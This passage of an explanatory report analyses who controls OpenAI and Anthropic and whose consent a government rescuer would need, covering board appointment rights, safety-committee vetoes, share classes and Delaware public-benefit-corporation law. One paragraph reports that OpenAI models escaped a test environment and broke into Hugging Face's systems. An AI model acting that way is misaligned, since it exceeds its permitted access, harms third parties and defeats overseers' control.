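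The arrangement also works as a takeover defence, which may be part of why it exists. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly in response to an unsolicited bid from Elon Musk. The same defence would also block a takeover by the Treasury.

### What the Foundation has to approve

Paragraph 7 of the California memorandum requires OpenAI Group to get the Foundation's written approval before six kinds of action, as long as the Foundation holds Class N. The table lists these approval rights with the other control rights a rescuer would face.

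| Act | Consent needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a director of OpenAI Group | The Foundation's board alone | California memorandum, paragraph 2 |
| Remove a director | The Foundation's board, or two-thirds of shareholders within the yearly limit | California memorandum, paragraph 2; certificate of incorporation, cited by Not For Private Gain |
| Sell material assets, or agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event" | The Foundation, in writing and in advance | California memorandum, paragraph 7 |
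| Issue or create shares that vote on the election of directors | The Foundation, with an exception for some Class B stock | California memorandum, paragraph 7 |
| Issue more Class N stock | The Foundation | California memorandum, paragraph 7 |
| Change the mission or the corporate governance guidelines | The Foundation | California memorandum, paragraph 7 |
| Change the charter or bylaws in a way that singles out Class N for harm | The Foundation | California memorandum, paragraph 7 |
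| Give up Class N | The Foundation's board | California memorandum, paragraph 2 |
| Release a new model | The Safety and Security Committee can delay or halt it | California memorandum, paragraphs 9 and 11 |

In venture-capital contracts, a "Deemed Liquidation Event" is usually a merger that gives new owners a majority, or a sale of nearly all the assets. The contract treats either one as if the company were closing down, so preferred shareholders get their money first.

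The Foundation must approve such a deal before OpenAI Group signs a definitive agreement, so OpenAI could not sign first and get consent weeks later, as Bear Stearns did. The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

Under the rule on voting shares, OpenAI Group's directors would need the Foundation's approval to create voting preferred stock for the government, the method officials used at AIG.

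The mostly non-voting preferred stock of the 2008 bank programme would fit much better, because paragraph 7 does not cover shares without a vote on directors. However, that stock let the Treasury elect two directors after six missed dividends. Stock with that right would need the Foundation's approval and would conflict with the Foundation's sole power to appoint directors. Officials would have to drop the term or persuade the Foundation to accept it.

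The exception for Class B stock might offer a way round the Foundation. OpenAI Group can authorise more Class B shares and issue them in "any acquisition transaction or similar transaction" without approval under the voting-share rule. The obvious use is to buy another company with stock. With creative structuring, the government might contribute a business, such as a data-centre operator, in exchange for Class B shares. This would probably not give it control of the board. The exception implies that Class B shares carry some kind of vote on directors, but the Foundation keeps the sole right to appoint them, and changing that would need its consent. The shares might still help a rescuer in a vote to remove directors.

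Paragraph 7 also leaves out borrowing. A federal loan secured on OpenAI's models would not obviously need the Foundation's approval when OpenAI signed it. It is harder to say whether the government would need that approval to seize and sell the models after a default. The memorandum leaves the details of the approval rights to "definitive documents", which might settle this.

Altman has suggested that each leading AI company give the government 5% of its equity, and the effect would depend on which shares OpenAI used. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has not clarified whether it would issue new shares or transfer existing ones, possibly the Foundation's. Issuing new shares without a vote on directors could avoid paragraph 7 and would dilute all existing shareholders. If the Foundation supplied the whole 5%, it would give up almost a quarter of its holding, worth more than $60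 billion, while Microsoft and the other investors gave up nothing. The Foundation would keep its Class N shares in both cases.

A rescuer may need the consent of other parties too. Delaware law normally requires a shareholder vote on a merger, and investors in private companies often negotiate vetoes over new stock that ranks ahead of theirs. The California memorandum contains no equivalent of Microsoft's old veto over mergers, but Microsoft may have kept some protection in its own contracts.

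Paragraph 13 also matters to a rescuer who wants to cut costs, because it requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation the staff, technology and support it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI Group cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

### When directors may consider only the mission

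OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only that mission on "safety and security issues", and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

Suppose OpenAI has ten days of cash left, and the only buyer wants to drop OpenAI's safety testing. An ordinary director would compare the buyer's price with what shareholders would get in a bankruptcy. If the sale counts as a safety issue, OpenAI's directors cannot consider that comparison. They also have to ignore the losses of lenders, suppliers and employees, even though officials would probably raise those losses with them.

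Officials would need to make their case in terms of the mission. They could argue that a bankrupt laboratory would lose its safety staff, or that its models might go to a worse owner. The directors could accept either argument in good faith and conclude, as in 2023, that their duty to the mission requires them to keep the company alive.

A lot depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, which the charter doesn't define, according to Bracy. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI has not publicly described how it interprets the phrase. Releasing a dangerous model is clearly such an issue and the interest rate on a government loan clearly isn't, but a sale of the whole company falls in between. The directors would have to classify it under severe time pressure, and whoever lost would probably sue.

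### A committee that can stop a product launch

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board. It oversees the safety of model development and deployment throughout OpenAI. The memorandum calls for a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the SSC an effective approval right. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

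This is a commercial risk for a rescuer, who would depend on OpenAI's sales to get its money back. Deutscher cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September 2026, or $12.5 billion a quarter. If the SSC held back a major model for three months and OpenAI lost a fifth of its revenue to competitors, that would be a loss of $2.5 billion. OpenAI could not easily absorb this, because it had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments in July.

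The committee's power over products already on sale is less clear. The memorandum refers to halting a "release", which most naturally means a new model. But the SSC can also require safety measures during deployment, and a strict enough measure could amount to withdrawing the product.

A lender might want OpenAI Group to promise to put its next model on sale by a certain date. OpenAI Group cannot safely promise that, because the committee that might stop the release belongs to the Foundation, a separate organisation. The Foundation could sign the loan agreement too, but its committee could hardly promise to approve a model it had not yet reviewed. A more realistic term would let the lender stop advancing money, or charge more, if a delay lasted beyond a set period. That would put financial pressure on the committee, which the mission-only rule is meant to prevent.

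Officials could instead ask the Foundation to narrow the committee's authority. The memorandum requires only that California's attorney general receive advance notice of a material change, so the protection depends heavily on the Foundation's board and the attorney general's response.

The SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can observe every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get. OpenAI Group would find it difficult to negotiate a rescue without his knowledge.

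### Is the Foundation's control real?

All these rights belong to the Foundation, so their value depends on whether its board would ever disagree with OpenAI Group's. The two boards have almost the same members. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman and Taylor, also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

Not For Private Gain warned in November 2025 that the power to appoint directors would be "effectively meaningless" if the people on both boards were loyal mainly to the business. In that case, the coalition argued, Class N would mostly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. OpenAI says that sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance".

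Both agreements with the attorneys general required OpenAI to have a second Foundation-only director within a year. Not For Private Gain complained in its September 2026 report that OpenAI had not yet named one. The two directors appointed in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, only to its own board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, acknowledges that his appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline, but dismisses it as the bare minimum and suggests a public-relations motive. Christiano and Kolter have two of the eleven votes, so the criticism of the numbers is fair whatever the motive.

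Directors' conflicts of interest could matter more in a rescue than in ordinary business. The *Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the California memorandum. Altman and Adam D'Angelo, both OpenAI directors, held personal stakes in Cerebras. A rescue would help decide whether suppliers like Cerebras got paid. Directors with stakes in those suppliers might have to step aside, and a cautious Foundation would probably hand the decision to a committee without such conflicts. Kolter and Christiano would be obvious members.

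If no director steps aside, the overlap between the two boards makes a rescue easier. A rescuer who persuades OpenAI Group's nine directors has already persuaded nine of the Foundation's eleven. The same overlap that critics say weakens oversight would therefore help the Treasury.

The best evidence that the Foundation uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the SSC had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up a release on many other occasions. He added that nobody at OpenAI had pushed back.

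The committee's power is real in practice, but Kolter was describing a company with plenty of investors. A delay then meant some lost revenue and perhaps some embarrassment for OpenAI. During a cash crisis, the same request for a delay could cause a missed debt payment, and there is no record of how the committee behaves under that kind of pressure. The public also doesn't know which models the committee delayed, or for how long.

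Critics find the events of July 2026 less reassuring. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The coalition Not For Private Gain reported in September that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The coalition could not establish whether the SSC had heard about earlier warning signs, and it rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the incident.

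The hack happened during internal testing, so it is weak evidence about whether the SSC would block a public release. But it raises doubts about whether a committee of part-time directors learns of problems in time to act. The coalition found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help with oversight, and in September it still had no chief executive. Taylor testified that OpenAI Group "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit can halt OpenAI's releases.

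The Foundation would be at a disadvantage in a fast rescue if it had no dedicated oversight staff. In 2025 its directors had independent financial advisers and months to consider the recapitalization, but in a crisis they might have only a weekend. It is not publicly known whether the board has its own lawyers, and the directors might have to rely on advice from people who work for the company asking for their consent.

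### What is still secret, and what a stock-market listing would change

Public documents are not enough to identify every consent a rescuer would need. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board resolution defining the SSC's authority, nor the contract that is supposed to give the committee its approval right. Not For Private Gain could not confirm that the contract remains in place. The agreement on free services to the Foundation is also private. Officials could demand these documents as a condition of lending, as any large lender would, but competing bidders and the public would know much less.

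A stock-market listing would make some of this public. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported in June that the company had begun the process without setting a date, and Deutscher now reports that the listing is planned for 2027. Bracy and Aguilar want the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully explains its governance risks. They say OpenAI would be the first charity-controlled company to go public.

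Nothing in the California memorandum ends the Class N rights when OpenAI goes public. They last as long as the Foundation holds the stock, and American exchanges already accept companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes. The Class N rights will therefore probably survive a listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both these rights and the SSC's contractual rights would survive.

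The Foundation could also agree to weaker rights before the listing if large investors insisted, as they did over the profit caps. Its board would have to decide to give up Class N, and any cut in the Foundation's rights would require notice to California's attorney general.

If Class N survives, the government could buy ordinary shares in a listed OpenAI on the open market without the Foundation's consent, and it would still have no right to appoint a director. But the shares would trade daily, so the public could see the price fall if the Foundation kept refusing a rescue.

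## Who controls Anthropic, and whose consent would a rescuer need?

Anthropic has already listed its shares on the stock market, as OpenAI plans to do in 2027. Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold stock to the public at $83 a share. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and the sale closed the next day, as Anthropic (2026) announced. It also sold $26 billion of stock privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

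Anthropic looks unlikely to need a rescue soon. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that the company expects to keep about $117 billion after fees. It has $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the twelve months after 30 September. But its longer-term commitments come to roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and it will struggle to pay them if its revenue stops growing.

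Officials who wanted to rescue Anthropic would have to deal with its seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The co-founders together own about a tenth of the company but have a majority of the general shareholder vote. The LTBT elects four of the seven directors.

### A stockholder that cannot profit

Anthropic's founders did not think public-benefit status was enough to protect the mission. Only stockholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them, so directors still have good reason to put stockholders' financial interests first. The company therefore set out to create "a different kind of stockholder", as it wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its 2023 explanation of the plan.

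*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by three lawyers who helped to design the trust, describes it as a purpose trust under Delaware law. The trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Their main power comes from a single share of Class T stock, which lets them elect directors.

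Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewal. They must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026. The founders can therefore argue against a candidate, but they have no vote on the appointment.

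When Anthropic listed, the trust had one vacancy and four trustees, whom Lichtenberg (2026) names in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of the fourth trustee, Ben Bernanke, on 9 July.

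Bernanke led the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, including when it lent to Bear Stearns and AIG. In a rescue of Anthropic, he would be one of the people officials had to persuade. As a trustee he has to serve the trust's purpose, so he might not favour a rescue even though he arranged some in 2008. He would understand the terms and know how much room officials usually have to improve them. He has only one vote, and with four trustees in office, officials would need three to be sure of a majority.

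The trustees have no money of their own at stake, and the trust, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, has no promised charitable spending to protect. They must consider stockholders' financial interests as part of the trust's purpose, so price is one consideration among others.

### Who sits on the board

Anthropic's board has seven seats. On 7 October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported six directors and a vacancy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, held the two seats elected by common stockholders. Yasmin Razavi held a seat elected by preferred stockholders. Since the listing, the general shareholder vote has covered all three seats.

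The trust appointed the other three directors: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, an official in Trump's first White House. Anthropic did not announce who had appointed Liddell, but loops inferred by elimination that it was the trust. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

Zinner also notes that filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. Without that approval, the trust could fill only three seats, the same number as the general vote fills. Whoever gives the approval could therefore decide whether the trust has a working majority.

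### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus filed on 26 October, divides money and votes among five classes of common stock. Its Class N is unrelated to OpenAI's Class N stock.

| Class | Holders | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Full | One per share, with 49.9% of the general vote between them |
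| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The LTBT, with one share | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, with one share | None | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

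These terms appear to have survived the last rounds of amendment. Zinner's account of the final prospectus gives the same 50.1% for the founders and the same board majority for the trust. The new charter creating the Class F share is now in force.

The Class F share's votes increase with the number of Class A shares. If there are 10 billion Class A shares, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic sells another billion Class A shares, that rises to about 11.04 billion. An investor can therefore buy any number of Class A shares without outvoting the founders.

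The founders got this power shortly before the listing. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its shareholders to approve it. In the filing, quoted by Reuters, Anthropic argued that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Class F lets them do so without losing control. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also votes shares that belong to two charities.

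The founders' majority would stop working in two situations. The first is a deadlock. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. A deal supported by 60% of Class A votes would then get 60% of the whole vote, so a rescuer with a lot of Class A stock would have some influence.

The second is the departure of most of the founders. Class F disappears once the number of founders in their holding company has stayed below three for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave. That is unlikely while Anthropic is doing well, but less so in a collapse, when competitors would be trying to hire them. Even then, officials would have to wait out the 90 days, which is too long for a company that needs money within days.

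Reuters reports that when Class F ends, Anthropic's board would split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an arrangement long used to defend against hostile takeovers. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust would keep its majority on the board. A rescuer who waited for the founders to leave would therefore face a board that is harder to replace quickly.

### What the founders decide and what the board decides

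The two kinds of control apply to different decisions. Delaware law sets some of the rules, notably that a board must approve a merger before stockholders vote on it.

| Decision | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| Elect or remove four of the directors | The trust, with a further approval for one seat |
| Elect the other three directors | The founders |
| Shareholder proposals | The founders |
| Borrow money, dismiss the chief executive, or issue shares that the charter already authorises | The board, where the trust's directors have a majority if all four seats are full |
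| Merge, sell nearly all the assets, or authorise more shares | The board first, then the founders |
| Change the trust's powers | Disputed; probably the founders and employees together |

A sale therefore needs the consent of both groups. Four directors can stop it before it reaches a shareholder vote. If they approve it, the founders alone can pass or defeat it in that vote.

A loan or a modest issue of new stock would need less consent, because the board can normally agree to either without a shareholder vote. The founders would still have a say through the directors they elect and Dario Amodei's position as chief executive, but officials would need to persuade only the four trust-elected directors to win a board vote.

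The trust is missing from most of the table. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Their influence comes from giving advice and choosing directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop the company's decisions, which is too strong if it means a veto.

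Suppose the board is about to sell Anthropic to a buyer the trustees consider reckless. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trustees could not refuse consent. To stop the sale, they would have to remove the directors who support it and find replacements willing to join a failing company, all before the board signs.

The trust's right to advance notice makes that more feasible. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post from the website AI Lab Watch, found that the company's charter required Anthropic to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock with 50% or more of the votes. The later charter that loops read in October 2026 also required notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable AI model.

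Five days is longer than the boards of AIG and Bear Stearns had in 2008. Trustees who supported a deal could presumably tell the board at once, leaving no practical reason to wait, but opponents would have time to organise.

The listing may have made the rule on shares much weaker. If the threshold is still 50%, a government that bought every Class A share would fall short, with 49.9% of the general vote. The rule on models matters more, because it could cover a rescue in which officials took the models, or a sale of Anthropic's technology without the rest of the company. A lender that took the models as security might also have to give notice before transferring them to another company.

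Anthropic has no publicly known equivalent of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Its board does have a safety and risk committee, which consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell in October. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had not seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on releases. This is a concern for oversight, but it would make a rescuer's investment somewhat safer because Anthropic's managers could promise a lender a launch date without worrying that a separate charity would block it.

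Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing, but they hold Class N stock, which lets them vote on a rescue only where the law gives them a vote. Investors and suppliers may also have influence through their contracts. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, offers to finance Anthropic's rent for chips through $42 billion of notes at 9% interest. Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights if Anthropic does not pay its rent. A rescuer would need to know whether any of these companies could withdraw funding or take back equipment while the board was still negotiating.

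### Can anyone override the trust?

If the trustees opposed a rescuer, the rescuer would want to know whether anyone else could remove the trustees' powers. People who have studied this question disagree, partly because they read different documents.

| Date | Document | Who could change the trust's powers against its will |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The trust agreement and charter, as Morley and colleagues describe them | A supermajority of stockholders, which grows over time |
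| June 2024 | The charter at that time, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* | A set threshold of stockholder votes, plus at least 75% of the board |
| 7 October 2026 | The charter as amended in September 2026, read by loops | Nobody, as far as the charter goes |
| 28 October 2026 | The preliminary prospectus, read by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* | The founders and employees together |

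In 2023 Anthropic called the stockholders' power to change the trust a "failsafe", because the trust was an experiment that might go wrong. Most changes would need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without it. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, because Anthropic expected to have less need to experiment by then and more to lose.

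Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the threshold at 75% of the voting power until November 2025, excluding Class T and non-voting preferred stock. An alternative route required majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. The wiki relies on automated checks, so it is not a strong source. Others have reported a threshold of 85% after November 2025.

The 2024 post's requirement that 75% of the board agree would strongly protect the trust if it still applied. On a board of seven, six directors would have to agree, because five are only 71%. At least three of those six would be directors the trust had elected and could remove.

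The 2023 and October 2026 answers are easier to reconcile than they look. Anthropic's charter sets out the rights of Class T stock, while the trust agreement governs the trust itself. Loops found no way in the charter to convert the Class T share without the trust's consent, and concluded that any failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The 2024 post had run into the same problem, because one article of the charter seemed to protect the trust for as long as Class T existed. The post said this reading "seems crazy" and set it aside.

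Mowshowitz's answer is probably the best guide to the current position. It is the only one of the four based on the prospectus, and it fits the creation of Class E, which Popular AI describes as a vote for employees on "specified protections". Such a vote would be odd unless employees had some part in changing those protections. The older thresholds also relied on classes of preferred stock that companies normally convert into common stock when they list.

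It is unclear how large a majority of employees the founders would need for an override, or whether the board has to act first. If an override requires a change to the charter, Delaware law would normally require the board to propose it, and the trust's directors could refuse. That would make the override almost useless to a rescuer in a hurry. If the founders and employees can use the trust agreement instead, they might not need the board at all, and the override could be a serious threat to trustees who were holding up a deal.

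The trust agreement should settle both points. Loops hoped the listing would lead Anthropic to publish it. Rijo reports that Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus, but whether they include the full agreement is unconfirmed. Officials could demand a copy before lending anything.

Public shareholders almost certainly cannot override the trust alone, because they have only 49.9% of the general vote. Even if the reported 85% threshold still applied and counted Class F, an override would need the founders' votes and about 70% of Class A votes. A government that wanted to override the trustees would therefore need the founders' support.

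A rescuer would probably need the employees' consent too. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, they may have a formal vote on whether the trust keeps its powers. Class E stock has no economic rights, but many employees own other stock in the company, and a rescue could decide whether that stock is worth anything. A rescuer with the founders' support might do better to spend its time persuading the staff than the trustees.

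### Is the trust powerless?

Critics had doubts about the trust before the listing. The 2024 post followed up on an earlier essay that argued the trust might be powerless, and its author still held most of those concerns after reading the charter. The public could not see the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how easily stockholders might interfere. It was also unclear who owned enough stock to use the failsafe.

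The agreement lets the company, and large stockholders who have held their shares for long enough, sue to enforce the trust. The author suspected that this was a loophole, but an independent person advised that it is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules. That makes the provision less worrying, though it could still matter in a rescue. The trustees' purpose includes Anthropic's pursuit of profit, so stockholders facing a total loss could sue them for obstructing a deal. The stockholders would have to show that the trustees had failed in their duty, which is much harder than showing that their decision had cost stockholders money.

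The designers saw these ties to the company as part of the balance. Morley and colleagues describe a trust that has independent trustees but consults the company about appointments and can ask it for information and resources. Anthropic may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The company wanted the trustees for extreme events, when commercial pressure might push managers towards releasing a dangerous model, and did not expect them to interfere in ordinary business. A bankruptcy or a sale to an unsuitable owner could reasonably count as an extreme event too.

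The trust has been slow to fill vacancies. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, left the trust in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, left in April 2024. The trust had not replaced either of them by June 2024. Of the five original trustees, only Shah remains. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, but by October he was no longer a trustee.

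The trustees' backgrounds have also changed. Christiano had founded an AI alignment research group, and Matheny had worked on AI and national security. The current trustees are experts in global health, defence policy, economics and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That is a fair criticism if the trust's job is to judge whether a model is dangerous. The current membership is arguably better suited to a rescue, because a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a national-security specialist cover much of what officials would want to discuss.

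Frazier called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". It is also a gamble on the trust's directors. Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell have all held senior positions in large organisations, and the trust cannot tell them how to vote. They might view a government's offer much as the directors of any other large company would. If they did, trustees who wanted a different answer would have to remove them.

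The empty board seat is the critics' clearest evidence. The trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. After Kreps resigned in May, the trust left his seat open for at least five months, so the directors it had elected held three of the six votes. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If a lender had made an offer that summer, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi could have accepted it over the objections of every director the trust had elected.

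## Does public-benefit status change what directors may do in a crisis?

OpenAI Group and Anthropic choose their directors differently, but both are PBCs, so Delaware law gives both boards the same basic duty. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can pay for safety research or treat suppliers generously only if they expect shareholders to gain eventually, whereas PBC directors can spend shareholders' money to benefit others even if they expect no such gain.

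Lawyers mostly had to guess how far that freedom extends in a crisis until July 2026, when a Delaware judge ruled on the rescue of a PBC that had nearly run out of cash.

### What the statute requires

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a public benefit corporation to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Anthropic names its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly.

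Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects and the public benefit, but it does not rank or weight them.

Under the same section, directors who do the balancing meet their duties if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Owning shares in the company is not by itself a conflict, but a personal stake in a supplier that a rescue would pay, such as the Cerebras holdings of two OpenAI directors, might well be one.

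Under this statute, directors owe no duty to people just because they have an interest in the public benefit, so a company can promise to benefit all of humanity without giving the public a right to enforce that promise. Employees, customers and safety groups can sue only if they own enough shares. Section 367 sets the minimum at 2% of the company's shares or, for a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

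At OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, a 2% stake is worth $25 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft own that much, but very few others could. Once OpenAI lists, a $2 million stake will be enough to sue. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single share with no economic rights, so it apparently could not sue and would have to replace the directors instead.

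Ordinary companies have no such minimum for shareholders who sue on the company's behalf, according to a casebook from H2O, a library of free legal textbooks. The PBC statute therefore makes it harder for shareholders to sue, even though it lets no one else enforce the public benefit.

### The duty to get the best price

When the directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. This rule is called the Revlon doctrine, after a 1986 case about the cosmetics company. Judges also examine such a sale more closely than everyday business decisions, because directors may have personal reasons to favour one buyer.

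In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public-benefit corporation could have considered what kind of owner he would be.

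Lawyers disagreed about how much of Revlon applies to a PBC. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued in 2014 that the doctrine does not apply. Frederick Alexander and colleagues suggested in the same year that part of it might. On their view, a court could check whether directors had made a reasonable effort to get the most total value from a sale, but leave them free to divide that value between shareholders and the public.

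In the ruling of 29 July 2026, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), Judge Nathan Cook cites both articles and largely agrees with Strine. Cook sits on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes.

### A rescue that ended up in court

The company in the case, MPower Financing, lends to international students. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025. The day before the deadline, two investment funds offered it $20 million. The funds already held about $109 million of MPower's debt and a quarter of its stock, and they wanted the right to exchange the debt for new shares at $2.04 each, a price later raised to $2.25. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The exchange would give the funds nearly 85% of the company, slightly more than the government took in AIG.

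MPower's board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. They hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser, who looked for a deal that would dilute the other shareholders less and gave outside bidders nine days to make an offer. The chief executive had recommended a shareholder vote, and holders of more than half the stock demanded one, but the committee approved the deal without it. The funds also received the right to appoint seven directors and a veto over new shares, borrowing, mergers and a bankruptcy filing.

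Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued the committee for breaching its duties and the funds for helping it do so. Cook dismissed both claims. He held that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price, because the statute requires them to balance other interests against it. He left open whether courts should still examine the sale of a PBC more closely than its everyday decisions, an approach he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny.

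Cook did not need to settle that point because section 365 already protected the committee. The shareholders had complained only about the search for a better price, which concerns one of the three interests. They had not alleged that the directors were poorly informed about the students or the public benefit. The test of "ordinary, sound judgment" did not help them either, because Cook read it as excluding only waste, where a company gets essentially nothing for what it gives up.

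The claim against the funds failed because there was no breach for them to aid. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) describes this result as particularly valuable to lenders and buyers. The other Delaware protections that directors commonly use may shield them but leave the buyer open to a lawsuit.

In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) conclude that a well-informed board without conflicts should have "significant protection and flexibility". They are not neutral about public benefit corporations, since their firm appears on Anthropic's prospectus and Simmerman helped design Anthropic's trust, but their reading of the ruling looks right.

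Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into Cook's ruling. The shareholders conceded that the committee was independent and had not been grossly negligent, and they sued without first using their right to inspect the company's records. A better-prepared lawsuit might survive. Delaware's Supreme Court could also disagree with Cook. He did not decide whether a rescuer that already controls a company owes duties of its own.

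### What changes at insolvency

A company is insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth or cannot pay its debts as they come due. Creditors then have first claim on what is left and gain a limited right to sue.

The Delaware Supreme Court defined that right in 2007 in *Gheewalla*. According to ABI's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Decision in Gheewalla Returns Clarity and Consistency*, creditors cannot sue directors directly for breach of duty, but they can enforce the duties of care and loyalty that directors owe to the company. Any damages go to the company, not to the creditor who sued.

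A successful rescue would not necessarily end such a lawsuit. Global Insolvency reports a later ruling that the company need not stay insolvent for the case to continue. Even if officials made an AI company solvent again, its lenders could still sue over decisions the board made the month before.

The right depends on the company's legal form. The law firm Proskauer explains that creditors of a limited liability company cannot sue in this way, even if it is insolvent. OpenAI's capped-profit business was a limited liability company by the time it became a PBC, so the conversion apparently gave its creditors this right.

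It is much less clear what a creditor could sue a PBC's directors for. A creditor could presumably still sue over carelessness or self-dealing. But section 367 requires a minimum shareholding for "any action" to enforce the balancing requirement. Read literally, that stops a landlord or lender without shares from arguing that the board struck the wrong balance. It would not stop Google, which is both a supplier to Anthropic and a large shareholder.

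### Two offers for a failing laboratory

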